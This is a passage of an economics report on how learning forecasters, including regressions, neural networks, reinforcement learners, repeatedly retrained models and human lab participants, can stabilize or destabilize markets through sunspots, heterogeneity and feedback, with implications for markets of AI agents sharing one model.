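If the agents then give the signal a very small weight, it affects their forecasts through both its own persistence and the exaggerated persistence they see in prices. After allowing for what the last price already captures, the signal's actual weight is about 9 per cent larger than the believed one, so the agents revise their belief upwards. As the signal explains more, they rely less on the last price. When their coefficient on the last price has fallen to about 0.81, the signal's actual and believed weights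 are equal, at about 0.35 or −0.35 depending on where the agents started.

The signal's persistence, φ, has to satisfy

α > 1/(1 + φ(1 − φ))

which is impossible if α is 0.8 or less. The hidden shock must also be persistent enough. In the asset market with 5 per cent interest, any signal with a persistence between about 0.05 and 0.95 meets the condition on α. If the hidden shock is very persistent, agents who include the signal can learn only the sunspot equilibria, and the one without the sunspot becomes unstable.

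Believing in the signal can make prices less volatile. In the worked example, the price variance is about 2 per cent above its rational expectations level with the sunspot and about 41 per cent above it without. Most of the excess variance comes from the shared omission, which leads everyone to overestimate how long price movements last. Agents who follow the irrelevant signal rely less on past prices. Branch and colleagues prove that prices vary less in the sunspot equilibrium than in the one without it when the hidden shock is sufficiently persistent, and their numerical work suggests that this holds more widely.

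An agent would gain little by noticing the mistake. Even one who knew the whole law of motion would forecast only slightly better. Across the cases in the paper, that advantage disappears if acquiring the knowledge costs the equivalent of 5 per cent of the price variance, and sometimes 1 per cent is enough. An agent who discovered the hidden shock but dropped the signal would forecast worse than the crowd. A longer price history may not correct the mistake either. An infinite history would in principle reveal the hidden shock, but in one numerical example agents still relied on the signal when they used the last 50 prices.

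The paper also applies the idea to economist Robert Shiller's finding that stock prices are about five times as volatile as expected dividends would justify. Hidden variation in the supply of shares and a signal with a persistence of about 0.98 together reproduce that figure. This shows that a statistical sunspot could be large enough to matter. It isn't evidence that one exists in the stock market, because the persistence was chosen to match the figure and the paper doesn't identify an actual signal.

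### Disagreement about what the signal is

In all these models, the agents agree on which signal they are observing. Patir (2019) points out in *Synchronization in Sunspot Models* that this is a strong assumption. One person might take the sunspot to be the sun's activity at 8 a.m. each day, and another might take it to be the activity a fixed time after sunrise. These are different series, but both are random and look equally plausible.

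In Patir's model, firms decide how much to produce before they know the demand for their product. They rely on surveys that mix news about that demand with forecasts of the whole economy, and they cannot separate the two. If the forecasters expect a random signal to raise total output, firms see strong surveys, produce more and make the forecast come true. All agents observe the same two random series and believe that the relevant signal is a mixture of them whose proportions change over time, but they disagree about how fast the proportions change.

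When the agents disagree only a little, they come close to a sunspot equilibrium, even though no two of them define the sunspot identically. As disagreement grows, they give the signal less weight, and past a critical level they practically ignore it and output becomes stable. In simulations with 800 agents and an intermediate amount of disagreement, the economy alternated between volatile periods, caused by beliefs lining up, and quiet periods after beliefs scattered.

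The critical level depends on how quickly the agents learn. In a simplified version with the simulations' parameters, half the agents think the mixture rotates one way and half think it rotates the other way, all at the same speed. The sunspot survives if that speed is less than about 1.4 times the speed of learning. Faster learners can therefore sustain a sunspot despite more disagreement, because they correct their weights before their interpretations drift far apart.

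Disagreement about the weight alone would not have this effect. Suppose that in the linear market at α = −2, half the agents start with b = 2 and half with b = 0. The price responds to the signal with the average weight, 1. Both groups learn from the same prices, so if they learn at the same speed, both end up at 1. Patir's agents, by contrast, keep reinterpreting the signal itself.

Competition may not weaken the sunspot either. When disagreement is low, the agents with the most unusual interpretations make the worst forecasts. Patir notes that if these agents drop out, the rest agree more closely and the sunspot gets stronger.

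The apparent conflict with Cass and Shell, for whom disagreement made sunspots matter, comes from a difference in what people disagree about. Cass and Shell's consumers disagree about how likely a known event is and can bet on it, while Patir's agents disagree about which event to watch, so their responses partly cancel out. Laboratory evidence from people is closer to Patir's case. In *Sunspots in the Laboratory*, Duffy and Fisher (2005) found that sunspots affected outcomes only when participants had a common understanding of what the signal meant.

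### Agents with a common model and common inputs

These economists were not writing about AI agents, so applying their results to a single-model market is an inference. Such a market might meet several of the conditions for a sunspot without anyone intending it. The agents may receive the same news feed, and whoever prepares their data decides for all of them whether they see an indicator's level or only its latest change. If the results on representation carry over, that decision alone could determine whether the agents can learn the sunspot.

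Branch and colleagues also assume that every agent omits the same variable, which would be unusual among people but natural among copies of a model. Models from different developers might omit different variables, and some might observe the hidden shock. That would probably leave less unexplained persistence for agents to attribute to an irrelevant signal, though the paper doesn't analyse a market with such a mix.

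Work on bank runs gives some reason to worry about AI agents sharing the same inputs. Shell describes a model by Chao Gu in which depositors receive separate signals unrelated to the bank's health. If the signals are highly correlated, they can determine, under some banking contracts, whether there is a full run, a partial run or none. A feed that sends every AI agent the same item would push the correlation between the agents' signals towards its maximum.

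Still, agents that share a model and a feed may interpret a signal differently. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) found that copies of one language model often fail to agree on a convention for reading a signal. If their readings differ persistently and in different directions, a single-model market could exceed Patir's critical level of disagreement. If the readings only vary randomly around a common one, the differences will largely average out across many agents and the sunspot will persist.

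A common model can also protect a market. The equilibrium without a statistical sunspot is stable when agents don't use the irrelevant signal, and a developer who removes the signal from the model's inputs removes it for every copy. Removing the signal is easier with a regression, which has a fixed list of variables, than with a language model, whose forecast may respond to anything in the text it reads.

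## What theory says about diverse forecasters

If similar forecasters can destabilize a market, diversity might help in two ways. Forecasters' errors could cancel out, and a market that a single forecasting rule would drive away from equilibrium could converge to it instead. A market can gain one of these benefits without the other.

### How far errors cancel

Suppose that N agents forecast a price. Each agent's error averages zero and has a standard deviation, or typical size, of σ, and the errors of any two agents have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average error is the sum of N variances of σ² and N(N − 1) covariances of ρσ², divided by N²:

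variance of the average error = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/N]

The (1 − ρ)/N term comes from errors specific to each agent, and it shrinks toward zero as the number of agents grows. The ρ term comes from errors the agents share, so adding more agents doesn't reduce it.

In the earlier example, 100 forecasters are each off by about 10 (σ = 10). In a market where α is 0.95, their errors move the price by about 0.95 if they are independent. If ρ is 0.6, the average error is about 7.8 and moves the price by about 7.4.

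| ρ | Typical price movement, 100 agents | Typical price movement, 1 million agents | Independent forecasters who would do as well as the 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 9.2 |
| 0.6 | 7.4 | 7.4 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 1 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 more than triples the price movement, and at 0.6 a hundred agents are equivalent to fewer than two independent ones. A later section covers the evidence on how correlated real AI models are.

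If all agents using a given model make the same error, the error in the market's average forecast depends on the number of models, not the number of agents. If each model has a typical error of 10, splitting the agents evenly between two models with uncorrelated errors reduces the typical error of the average forecast to about 7.1, and splitting them among four such models reduces it to 5. If the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.6, it falls only to about 8.9.

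These figures apply when agents make new errors each round. If each agent has a lasting bias, feedback multiplies the average bias by the factor α/(1 − α) from the first section, which is 19 here. A hundred agents with independent biases of about 10 would typically leave the price 19 away from equilibrium. Under strong positive feedback, it takes a very large number of agents for even independent biases to cancel out.

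In a market that fails the stability test, such as one with α = 1.1, cancellation means that diverse forecasters disturb the price less, but any remaining disturbance still grows.

### Learners who differ

Giannitsarou (2001), in *Stability Analysis of Heterogeneous Learning in Self-Referential Linear Stochastic Models*, asked whether diverse learners converge under the same condition as identical ones. The paper models two groups of agents who all know the correct form of the forecasting model. The groups differ in where their beliefs start, how strongly they react to new data, or how they estimate the model's parameters.

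Different starting beliefs do not change the stability condition for least-squares learners. Both groups see the same prices, so their beliefs move closer together for any value of α. Once they agree, they behave like identical learners, and their common belief converges only if α is below 1.

In a market with α = 1.1 and an equilibrium of 60, suppose half the agents start with a forecast of 50 and half with 70. The average forecast and the price are then both 60, and both groups move towards 60. If the optimists start at 71 instead, the average is 60.5 and the price is 60.55. The two groups' forecasts still converge, but their shared forecast drifts away from 60.

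Lasting differences in speed or method can in principle change the condition for stability. Giannitsarou's alternative to least squares is stochastic gradient learning, a simpler method that doesn't track how much the inputs usually vary. *Heterogeneous Learning* (2003) concludes that stability when everyone learns the same way does not in general imply stability when they learn differently. In the paper's 2001 draft, however, none of these differences changed the condition in four families of standard economic models. For a market like the one in this report, the condition was still that α be below 1. But in simulations of a farm market, diverse learners often converged much faster than identical ones.

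Differences in speed matter more when the groups also affect the price differently. Honkapohja and Mitra (2004), in *Learning Stability in Economies with Heterogenous Agents*, a paper that a journal published in 2006, studied this case. Let A₁ be how far the price moves when everyone in group 1 raises their forecast by one unit, and let A₂ be the same for group 2. The market's α is then A₁ + A₂. If the groups differ only in their starting beliefs, this total is all that matters. If they keep learning at different speeds, δ₁ and δ₂, the market must also satisfy

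δ₁(A₁ − 1) + δ₂(A₂ − 1) < 0

Suppose A₁ is 2 and A₂ is −1.5. Group 1 would destabilize the market on its own, but group 2 pulls the price back, and their sum, 0.5, passes the usual test. If both groups learn at the same speed, the left-hand side is −1.5 and the market converges. If group 1 learns three times as fast as group 2, the left-hand side is 0.5 and the market diverges. Group 2 has the same weight in the market in both cases, but in the second it corrects the price too slowly.

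Honkapohja and Mitra's main example is a central bank. In their model, the public's learning tends to push the economy away from equilibrium, and the bank must offset this by setting interest rates according to its own forecasts. If the bank learns as fast as the public, the economy is stable for any strength of response up to 11.6 on the paper's scale. If the bank learns half as fast, the strength must be between 2 and 11.6. At a fifth of the public's speed, it must be between 10.8 and 11.6, and at a tenth, no strength keeps the economy stable.

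The asset market does not have this problem. Honkapohja and Mitra prove that if every group's forecast moves a single price in the same direction, differences in speed and method cannot destabilize the market as long as the total effect is below 1. *Economic Dynamics Under Heterogeneous Learning* (Kolyuzhnov, 2008) gives a stricter test for cases where the directions are unknown. The market is stable at every combination of speeds if the absolute values of the effects add up to less than 1. The example with effects of 2 and −1.5 fails this test because the absolute values add up to 3.5.

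All these results concern learners whose steps shrink over time. When agents have a constant gain, a mix of speeds can stabilize a market with strongly negative feedback. At α = −1.5, the market is unstable if all agents forecast the last price, but becomes stable if half of them switch to a gain of 0.05. The alternating swings then shrink by about 23 per cent a round, and the slower drift by about 7 per cent. The slow half reduces the overshooting because its forecasts hardly move. But no mix of speeds can stabilize a market with α above 1.

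Slowing every agent would also work at α = −1.5, so the benefit comes from slower adjustment rather than variety. Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, reached a similar result for several decision-makers who predict an outcome that their predictions influence. Under suitable conditions the group converges to the best outcome, but if agents update too aggressively, the system can become unstable and even chaotic.

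### Adding agents who ignore the trend

Diversity of rules can stabilize a market that diversity of starting beliefs cannot. Suppose most agents are trend followers, who forecast the last price plus 1.3 times its last change. A share w of agents, the anchors, always forecast the fundamental value. If x is the gap between the price and that value, then

x(t) = α(1 − w) × [x(t − 1) + 1.3 × (x(t − 1) − x(t − 2))]

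The gap shrinks to zero if 1.3 × α(1 − w) is below 1. When α is 0.95, w must be above about 19 per cent for this to happen.

Without anchors, the price swings around its fundamental value, and the swings grow by about 11 per cent a round. After a stray rise of 1, the price climbs to about 14 above its fundamental value before falling. If 30 per cent of agents are anchors, the price peaks at only about 1.5 above its fundamental value after the same rise, and the swings then halve roughly every ten rounds.

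The anchors help because they pull the average forecast towards the fundamental value. Identical agents could do the same. If every agent gave 30 per cent of the weight to the fundamental value and 70 per cent to the trend, prices would follow the same path. Variety doesn't help if it doesn't change the average forecast. For example, replacing the trend followers with two equal groups, one multiplying the last change by 0.6 and the other by 2, would not affect prices, because the average multiple would still be 1.3.

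In this market, the anchors also forecast less accurately than the trend followers unless anchors make up more than about 47 per cent of agents. Suppose 20 per cent of agents are anchors and the trend followers forecast a price 10 above the fundamental value. The price comes out 7.6 above it, so the trend followers miss by 2.4 and the anchors by 7.6. If agents choose rules by recent accuracy, some anchors will start following the trend. Once anchors make up less than 19 per cent of agents, the market becomes unstable.

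### Agents who switch to what has worked

Brock and Hommes (1998), in *Heterogeneous beliefs and routes to chaos in a simple asset pricing model*, built a market in which agents can change their rules. Each agent chooses from a fixed menu, guided by how well each rule has recently paid. The share choosing rule h is

share of h = exp(βU_h) / (sum of exp(βU) over all rules)

where U is a rule's latest profit, minus any cost of using it. The number β, the intensity of choice, measures how strongly agents respond to differences in profit. At β = 0 they divide evenly among the rules. If there are two rules and one earned 1 more than the other, it attracts 73 per cent of agents at β = 1 and 97 per cent at β = 3.6. As Rawat points out, such agents learn how much weight to give each rule, but they do not learn a model of the market.

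*Complex Evolutionary Systems in Behavioral Finance* (Hommes and Wagener, 2008) works through a version with an interest rate of 10 per cent. Fundamentalists pay a fee of 1 each period for information and forecast that the price will return to its fundamental value. Trend followers pay nothing and forecast that the next gap between the price and its fundamental value will be 1.2 times the last one they saw.

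When the price is close to its fundamental value, the two rules give almost the same forecast and earn almost the same profit before the fee, so few agents pay it. Under the switching formula, the fundamentalists' share falls to 1/(1 + e^β). Each period multiplies a small gap between the price and its fundamental value by 1.2/1.1 times the trend followers' share, so the gap shrinks only if more than one agent in twelve is a fundamentalist. At β = 2, about 12 per cent of agents are fundamentalists and the market is stable, but at β = 3 fewer than 5 per cent are, and the price moves away from its fundamental value.

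The price's behavior changes at a β of about 2.4. Just above that, the price settles either too high or too low. Above about 3.3, it cycles instead of settling, and at still higher values of β its movements become chaotic, meaning they never repeat even without random shocks.

In this market, bubbles end because betting against them becomes worth the fee. Without random shocks, the gap between the price and fundamental value never grows by as much as the 10 per cent interest agents could earn, so fundamentalists earn more than trend followers before the fee, even while a bubble grows. Their advantage increases roughly with the square of the gap. When that advantage gets close to the fee, enough agents become fundamentalists to bring the price back down. The two rules then give similar forecasts again, and agents stop paying the fee.

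Hommes (2005), in *Heterogeneous Agent Models*, describes the same pattern in a farm market with α at −2.7. Farmers can repeat last year's price for free or buy a perfect forecast for 1. The market is stable if at least about 31 per cent of them buy the forecast. With very strong switching, everyone uses the free rule until its errors become expensive, and then everyone buys the forecast. This brings the price back to equilibrium, which makes the forecast seem unnecessary. If the perfect forecast is free, the market is stable at every β, because at least half the farmers always use it.

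### Instability without a fee

Removing the fee does not always stabilize an asset market. In another of Brock and Hommes's examples, fundamentalists trade with optimists and pessimists, and all three forecasting rules are free. Optimists always expect a price some fixed amount above the fundamental value, and pessimists expect one the same amount below it. The two biases would cancel if the groups' shares stayed equal, but when agents switch readily, they crowd into whichever biased rule has just been profitable, and the price cycles. As β grows without limit, the cycle comes to repeat every four periods. All three rules then earn the same on average, so competition never eliminates the biased ones.

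An example with four free rules and 1 per cent interest makes the strongest case against diversity:

| Rule | Forecast of the next gap | Outcome if everyone always used it |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentalist | 0 | Price stays at its fundamental value |
| Optimistic trend follower | 0.9 × last gap + 0.2 | Price settles about 1.8 above value |
| Pessimistic trend follower | 0.9 × last gap − 0.2 | Price settles about 1.8 below value |
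| Pure trend follower | 1.01 × last gap | Gap stays as it is |

If everyone used the same one of these rules, the price would be stable apart from random shocks, although it might settle at the wrong level. It would also be stable if the four rules had fixed, equal shares of the market, since any gap between the price and its correct level would shrink by about 30 per cent each period. But when agents can switch rules, the price starts to cycle at a β of about 50, and Hommes and Wagener show chaotic prices at about 90.

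In this model, a variety of forecasting rules causes no instability as long as agents don't switch between them. At high β, most agents switch at the same time to whichever rule has just done best, so the market repeatedly loses its diversity even though diverse rules remain available.

Agents may abandon the fundamental rule even when keeping it would be best. In a version of the four-rule market with a slightly stronger trend rule, Hommes and Wagener tracked the wealth of a trader who never switched rules. The fundamentalist grew richer over time, while the trend followers lost money on average. But fundamentalists lose money during a bubble and make most of their gains when it bursts, so agents who look only at the latest profits abandon the rule at the wrong time. A longer memory may not help, since giving more weight to past profits in the market with the fee leads to instability in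 much the same way as raising β.

A newer simulation also suggests that a stabilizing minority would have reason to give up its strategy. In *Network versus market information in coupled opinion-return dynamics* (2026), trend followers earn more than contrarians when contrarians are few, and nearly the same when the two groups are about equal in size. This holds at all four switching costs tested.

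There is some evidence that people do follow recent success. Hommes and Wagener cite retirement savings data from the fund company Vanguard. New savers put 58 per cent of their money into shares in 1992 and 74 per cent in 2000, after share prices had risen strongly, but only 54 per cent in 2002, after prices had fallen. These figures show that savers chased returns, but they don't establish that β is high enough for chaos. The case against diversity depends on the size of β, which for AI agents may depend on their instructions as much as on the model. A later section covers experiments on whether language models also follow recent success.

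### Which kind of diversity to look for

Under strongly negative feedback, the main danger is that agents overshoot together, and a mix of updating speeds can prevent this. As the central bank example shows, the market should not depend on slow-reacting agents for its corrections. Under strong positive feedback, a mix of speeds does little for stability. The market then needs agents whose rule pulls the average forecast towards the fundamental value, and who keep to that rule while it is losing.

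Diversity in errors is useful in either kind of market, and it may be the easiest kind to get, since a firm can use another developer's model. But it cannot replace diversity in rules. Suppose every agent follows the trend, as in the market without anchors, and half of them switch to a second model. Its errors are unrelated to the first model's, but it extrapolates in the same way. The typical disturbance falls by about 30 per cent, but the swings still grow by 11 per cent a round, so they reach any given size only about three rounds later than they would have with one model.

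## Neural networks and reinforcement learners as forecasters

So far, the agents have mostly run regressions or followed fixed rules. A neural network, by contrast, can fit almost any pattern, and a reinforcement learner may never produce an explicit forecast. The E-stability test could therefore pass markets that these agents would destabilize, or fail markets that they would keep steady.

### Neural networks trained on forecast errors

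Ashwin, Beaudry and Ellison (2024), in *Neural Network Learning for Nonlinear Economies*, extended the test to agents who forecast with a small neural network. All the agents share one network, so this is a single-model economy. After each period they adjust every number in the network by gradient descent:

new value = old value + (1/t) × forecast error × slope

The slope is how much the forecast would have risen if that number had been slightly higher. So when inflation is above the forecast, each number moves in the direction that would have raised the forecast.

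The steps shrink over time, as they do in least-squares learning, so the same mathematics applies. An equilibrium is a setting of the network at which the average update is zero, and it is learnable if every eigenvalue of the average update's derivative at that setting has a negative real part.

The paper's main example is a central bank that wants to keep inflation within a range and changes its interest rate only when inflation leaves that range. Inside the range, a rise in expected inflation makes borrowing cheaper in real terms, so people spend more and actual inflation rises by more than the expectation did. In one illustration, α is 2 inside the range. Outside the range, the bank raises its rate by 5 points for each further point of inflation, which cuts α to 1/3.

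Six different shocks can hit this economy. The two smallest leave inflation within the range, and the other four push it out. Each shock repeats next period with probability p, and otherwise one of the other five takes its place. If r is the bank's response (here 5) and k measures how strongly interest rates affect inflation (here 1), agents can learn this equilibrium only if

p < [4r − 6 − k(1 + r)] / [(4r − 6)(1 + k)]

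which comes to about 0.29.

If next period's shock were unrelated to this period's, p would be 1/6. A general rise in expectations would then face an average α of about 0.89, since the bank reacts after four of the six shocks. As shocks become more persistent and p rises, a mistake made inside the range is more likely to be followed by another period inside it, where α is 2 and the mistake grows.

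This limit does not depend on the network. Agents who kept a separate average for each of the six shocks would face the same limit under the ordinary E-stability test.

The network in this example is also complex enough to represent the equilibrium exactly. More generally, according to the universal approximation theorem, a network with enough nodes can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes. But whether agents can learn an equilibrium depends on how inflation responds when they all use slightly wrong settings, and a larger network would not change that response.

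When p is above about 0.58, the agents' beliefs settle on a different equilibrium, in which inflation is always outside the target range. There can be several such equilibria, and the network's initial settings determine which one the agents reach.

Ashwin and colleagues also simulated a richer economy with a 32-node network, in which persistence comes from the weight of last period's output in this period's output. Inflation keeps returning to the middle of its range when that weight is 0.75, but spends most of its time near one of two resting points outside the range when the weight is 0.95. By the paper's formula, the crossover is at 0.875. The agents' forecast errors passed a demanding test of unpredictability, so the agents could not have learned from their own record that the economy had a calmer equilibrium.

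An outside observer could also wrongly infer that sunspots affect this economy. A standard statistical test on data simulated with a weight of 0.95 favoured a model with sunspots by odds of roughly 20 to 1, although the simulation contained none.

An earlier paper by the same economists, *The Unattractiveness of Indeterminate Dynamic Equilibria* (Ashwin, Beaudry and Ellison, 2021), suggests that these results don't depend on neural networks. In it, agents with simpler learning methods ended up behaving in almost the same way, though their errors were slightly predictable.

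The 2024 paper concludes that agents cannot learn sunspots in its main example, because the eigenvalue for the weight on the sunspot is exactly zero. This is a weak reason, since a zero eigenvalue means only that the weight tends neither to return after a disturbance nor to move further away. Evans and McGough counted the sunspot in the linear market at α = −2 as learnable, even though that market had the same property. A more basic obstacle in the target-range economy is that, with k at 1, a sunspot can exist only if p is at least 0.375, and at that level the agents can't learn to forecast inflation within the range even without a sunspot, however strongly the bank reacts outside it.

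### When the learning rule changes the answer

Stochastic gradient learners can fail to converge to an equilibrium even when it is E-stable. Giannitsarou found no such cases in several standard models with mixed learners, but later gave an economic example of one.

The conflict arises because these learners revise a coefficient faster when its input varies more, whereas least squares corrects for this. For example, a market might have two unrelated indicators, where raising the believed coefficient on the first by 1 raises both actual coefficients by 2, and raising the one on the second by 1 lowers both by 1.5. These effects come from Honkapohja and Mitra's two-group market, but are applied here to coefficients instead of groups. If agents revise both coefficients at the same speed, their mistakes fade. But if the first indicator has three times the variance of the second, gradient learners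 revise its coefficient three times as fast, and their beliefs move away from the equilibrium.

Rescaling the two inputs to equal variance would restore stability, so a routine choice in preparing data can determine whether a market converges. In the simplest markets, where each coefficient feeds back only on itself and with the same α, the scale affects only the speed.

Social learning appeared to contradict the test more strongly. Here each agent has its own forecast, some forecasts change at random, and agents copy whichever of two randomly chosen forecasts has the better record. In earlier simulations, such agents had kept an economy steady under passive monetary policy, in which the central bank reacts too weakly to inflation for the equilibrium to be E-stable.

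Evans and McGough (2023), in *Social learning and expectational stability*, reproduced the puzzle in a market with α = 1.01 and 300 agents. The market showed no sign of instability after a million periods. Yet they also showed that, under some simplifying assumptions, the long-run behaviour of social learners follows the E-stability equation, according to which this market diverges.

This happens because the agents judge a forecast against the whole history of prices. The best-scoring forecast is therefore the one closest to the average of all past prices, which new prices barely change. Least-squares learners at α = 1.01 would need about 10³⁰ times as much data before their distance from equilibrium doubled, and the average in this market moves at the same pace. When Evans and McGough instead rewarded forecasts for being close to the latest price, instability usually appeared within 10,000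 periods, though the timing varied considerably between runs.

They call this "stable instability". It could make a passive policy look safe for longer than any central bank will exist, but the same inertia prevents agents from adapting. In another simulation, the central bank cut its inflation target from 5 per cent to zero after 100 periods. The agents hardly responded to anything new, which kept the economy near its old equilibrium even under an active policy, which makes the new equilibrium E-stable. Inflation barely fell in a million periods, while output dropped and stayed low.

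Unlike the neural-network study, this one models a population whose members hold different forecasts. Those differences don't explain the apparent stability, because Evans and McGough produced the same result with ordinary adaptive learners by making the learners' forecasts move towards the average of all past prices.

### Retraining a deployed model

Machine learning researchers study the same feedback under the name performative prediction. In the basic setting, a developer repeatedly refits a single predictor to the data that its last version produced.

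Perdomo and colleagues proved in 2020, in the original *Performative Prediction* paper, that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if the data do not respond too strongly to the model. The condition is

ε < γ/β

where the symbols have their own meanings in this literature:

- ε, the sensitivity, limits how far the data can shift when the model's parameters change by one unit.
- γ is the least curvature of the loss, the measure of error that training minimizes. (It is not the gain.)
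- β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the parameters or the data change.

At a stable point, retraining the model on the data it has produced gives back the same model. This is the counterpart of T(a) = a.

The comparison with α is exact in the price market. Suppose one model supplies every forecast and the developer trains it to minimize squared errors. Then γ equals β, ε is the absolute value of α, and the condition becomes −1 < α < 1. Each retraining replaces the forecast with the average price that the old forecast produced, as agents with a gain of 1 do.

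| α | E-stable? | Retraining guaranteed to converge? | What full retraining does |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | Yes | No | Diverges, in growing swings |
| −0.5 | Yes | Yes | Converges |
| 0.95 | Yes | Yes | Converges slowly |
| 1.1 | No | No | Diverges in one direction |

ε has no sign, so it does not distinguish the first row from the last. Slower updating would stabilize only the first, so a developer who knows that ε is too large still needs to know the direction of the feedback.

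The condition guarantees convergence even in the worst case, so breaking it does not always lead to divergence. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that retraining *can* diverge when εβ/γ is above 1. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) shows that outside the guaranteed range, gradient descent may fail to converge even with access to the full data distribution.

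The guarantee is less useful for neural networks because it requires the loss to be strongly convex, roughly a bowl with no flat directions, and a neural network's loss is generally not convex in its parameters. Perdomo and colleagues found that without strong convexity, retraining may fail to converge however weak the feedback is. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* states more generally that there is no guarantee if any of the theorem's three assumptions fails.

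*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that repeated retraining can converge to a stable point where the model has the worst possible results. Suppose a trader who holds x units earns a return of 0.8x on each, because its own buying raises the price, and bears a risk cost of x²/2. If it treats the latest return as fixed, its best holding equals that return, so each retraining cuts its position to 80 per cent of the last one and the position shrinks towards zero. But its actual gain is 0.8x² − 0.5x², or 0.3x², which is lowest when it holds nothing.

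This problem arises when the model chooses actions, or when its developer wants something besides forecast accuracy. It doesn't arise in the linear price market if the developer cares only about accuracy, because the equilibrium forecast is also the most accurate one.

A single predictor can measure its whole effect on the data, but when several predictors share a market, each may see only part of the feedback. Suppose ten firms each supply a tenth of the forecasts in a market with α = −1.5. A firm that changed its model while the others kept theirs fixed would measure a sensitivity of 0.15 and conclude that retraining was safe. But if all ten retrain fully on each new price, their deviations grow by half each round. The multi-agent model by Piliouras and Yu, described in the previous section, covers this kind of case.

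### Reinforcement learners

In the Bank of England working paper *Deep reinforcement learning in a monetary model*, Chen, Cont and colleagues (2025) directly compared adaptive learning with reinforcement learning. They took an economy that economists had already analysed with the E-stability test and replaced its household with a reinforcement learner built from neural networks. The household chooses how much to spend, save and work. It knows nothing about the economy and learns only from the utility, or satisfaction, that each choice brings.

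The economy has two equilibria, one with inflation at the central bank's target of about 4 per cent a year and one with inflation at about 0.6 per cent. Monetary policy is active near the first, meaning that interest rates rise by more than inflation does, and passive near the second. Fiscal policy is passive if taxes rise enough to keep government debt under control, and active if they do not. This gives four regimes:

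| Monetary policy | Fiscal policy | Adaptive learners | Reinforcement learner, with early stopping | Reinforcement learner, without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Passive | Converge | Converges | Finds the equilibrium, then leaves |
| Passive | Active | Converge | Converges | Not tested |
| Active | Active | Do not converge | Converges | Not tested |
| Passive | Passive | Do not converge | Converges | Not tested |

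Chen and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learners can learn all the equilibria, whether or not they are locally stable. That conclusion depends on early stopping. Once one of the household's choices comes within 0.01 per cent of its equilibrium value, the program fixes it there. The program also corrects savings once, by an amount calculated from the equilibrium. In the main experiments, the household could only choose values within roughly 1 per cent of the equilibrium to begin with.

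These results show that the learner can find an equilibrium in each regime. They can't show that it would return to it after a disturbance, which is what E-stability is about, because the program prevents the learner from leaving. Early stopping is common in machine learning, but here it requires knowing the answer in advance.

The experiment without early stopping is more informative, though it covers only the first regime, where adaptive learners converge. The household reached the equilibrium after about 750,000 learning steps and then drifted away. When the researchers extended the run to 10 million steps, the household moved around the equilibrium in long cycles. Giving it a memory forty times as long made little difference. So E-stability was not enough to keep this learner at the equilibrium.

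Chen and colleagues attribute the drift to the household continually trying to improve on a solution that it cannot recognise. Another possible reason, which they do not test, is that the household is the only one in the economy, so its spending sets the inflation rate. The rational expectations equilibrium assumes that households are too small to affect inflation and take it as given. A learner that can move inflation may find better choices, much as the trader above would have gained by accounting for its own effect on the price. If this is the cause, many separately trained households might not drift in the same way, but copies that learned from their pooled results might, since they would move inflation together.

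The results also depend on technical settings. The researchers had to cut the learning rate to a ten-thousandth of the software's default before the household converged. With ten different random starting points, some runs took far longer than others, and some crossed the equilibrium without triggering the stopping rule. Rawat describes such problems as typical of reinforcement learning. There is no general guarantee that a program will converge to the best behaviour, except in small problems where it can store a separate value for every situation, and a program can settle on poor behaviour without any sign that something is wrong.

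One such setting is how much the agent experiments. *Can an AI Agent Hit a Moving Target?* (Shi, 2025) also modelled a single representative household and had the central bank raise money growth from zero to 1 per cent per period. Inflation rose to 1 per cent, in line with the money supply, when the household experimented a lot, but settled at around 1.5 per cent when it experimented less. Both households moved towards the rational expectations outcome, but neither reached it. The two economies had the same structure and learning algorithm, so knowing that agents share an algorithm would not be enough to predict where their market will settle.

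## Laboratory markets with human forecasters

Theory doesn't establish which forecasting rules people use, and it is hard to tell from real markets because nobody knows the fundamental value of a company's shares, and a trader's orders depend on cash and appetite for risk as well as on forecasts. In a learning-to-forecast experiment, participants only submit forecasts, and a computer makes the trades that would suit someone who believed them. The experimenters choose the asset's payments and the interest rate, so they know its fundamental value. Apart from small random shocks, only the forecasts can move the price away from that value.

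### Bubbles in a market of six

*Expectations and bubbles in asset pricing experiments* (Hommes and three colleagues, 2008) reports the best-known of these experiments. Six people forecast the price of one asset for 50 periods. The asset paid an average of 3 per period, and the interest rate was 5 per cent. The price was (average forecast of next period's price + 3) / 1.05, the same formula as in the earlier asset market, so α was 1/1.05 and the fundamental value was 60.

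Each participant advised an imaginary pension fund. *Machine Spirits* (Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, 2026), which reports the same market run with language models, sets out the rules in detail. Participants knew the average payment and the interest rate, so they could have calculated the value of 60 by dividing the payment by the rate. They also knew that a higher forecast made their fund buy more. They did not know the formula, the number of other participants or anyone else's forecasts. A forecast that missed by e earned 1,300 − (1,300/49) × e² points, and a miss of 7 or more earned nothing. The software rejected forecasts above 1,000, but participants discovered this only if they tried one.

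Very large bubbles formed in five of the six markets, with prices as high as fifteen times the fundamental value. Rational expectations allow bubbles in which the gap between price and fundamental value grows by 5 per cent a period, but these bubbles grew faster. The instructions suggested that the first prices would lie between 0 and 100, and a rational bubble starting at 100 would have reached only about 500 by the last period.

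*Expectations and bubbles in asset pricing experiments* attributes the bubbles to trend following, and the timing of the forecasts made it unusually powerful. When participants forecast next period's price, the latest price they had seen was last period's, so anyone who expected the last change to continue at the same pace had to add it twice. If everyone did that, a stray rise of 1 would carry forecasts to the cap of 1,000 in about a dozen periods. The cap would then reverse the trend. With everyone forecasting 1,000, the price would stop rising at 955. Trend followers would then forecast 955, the price would fall to 913, and they would extrapolate the fall.

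### The same equilibrium with opposite feedback

The same research group had earlier tried to compare asset markets with farm markets, but participants forecast two periods ahead in the asset markets and one in the farm markets, so it was hard to tell which difference mattered. Heemeijer and colleagues solved this by asking everyone to forecast the next period's price. They used the two matched pricing rules from the first section, which share an equilibrium of 60 and have an α of 20/21 (positive feedback) or −20/21 (negative feedback).

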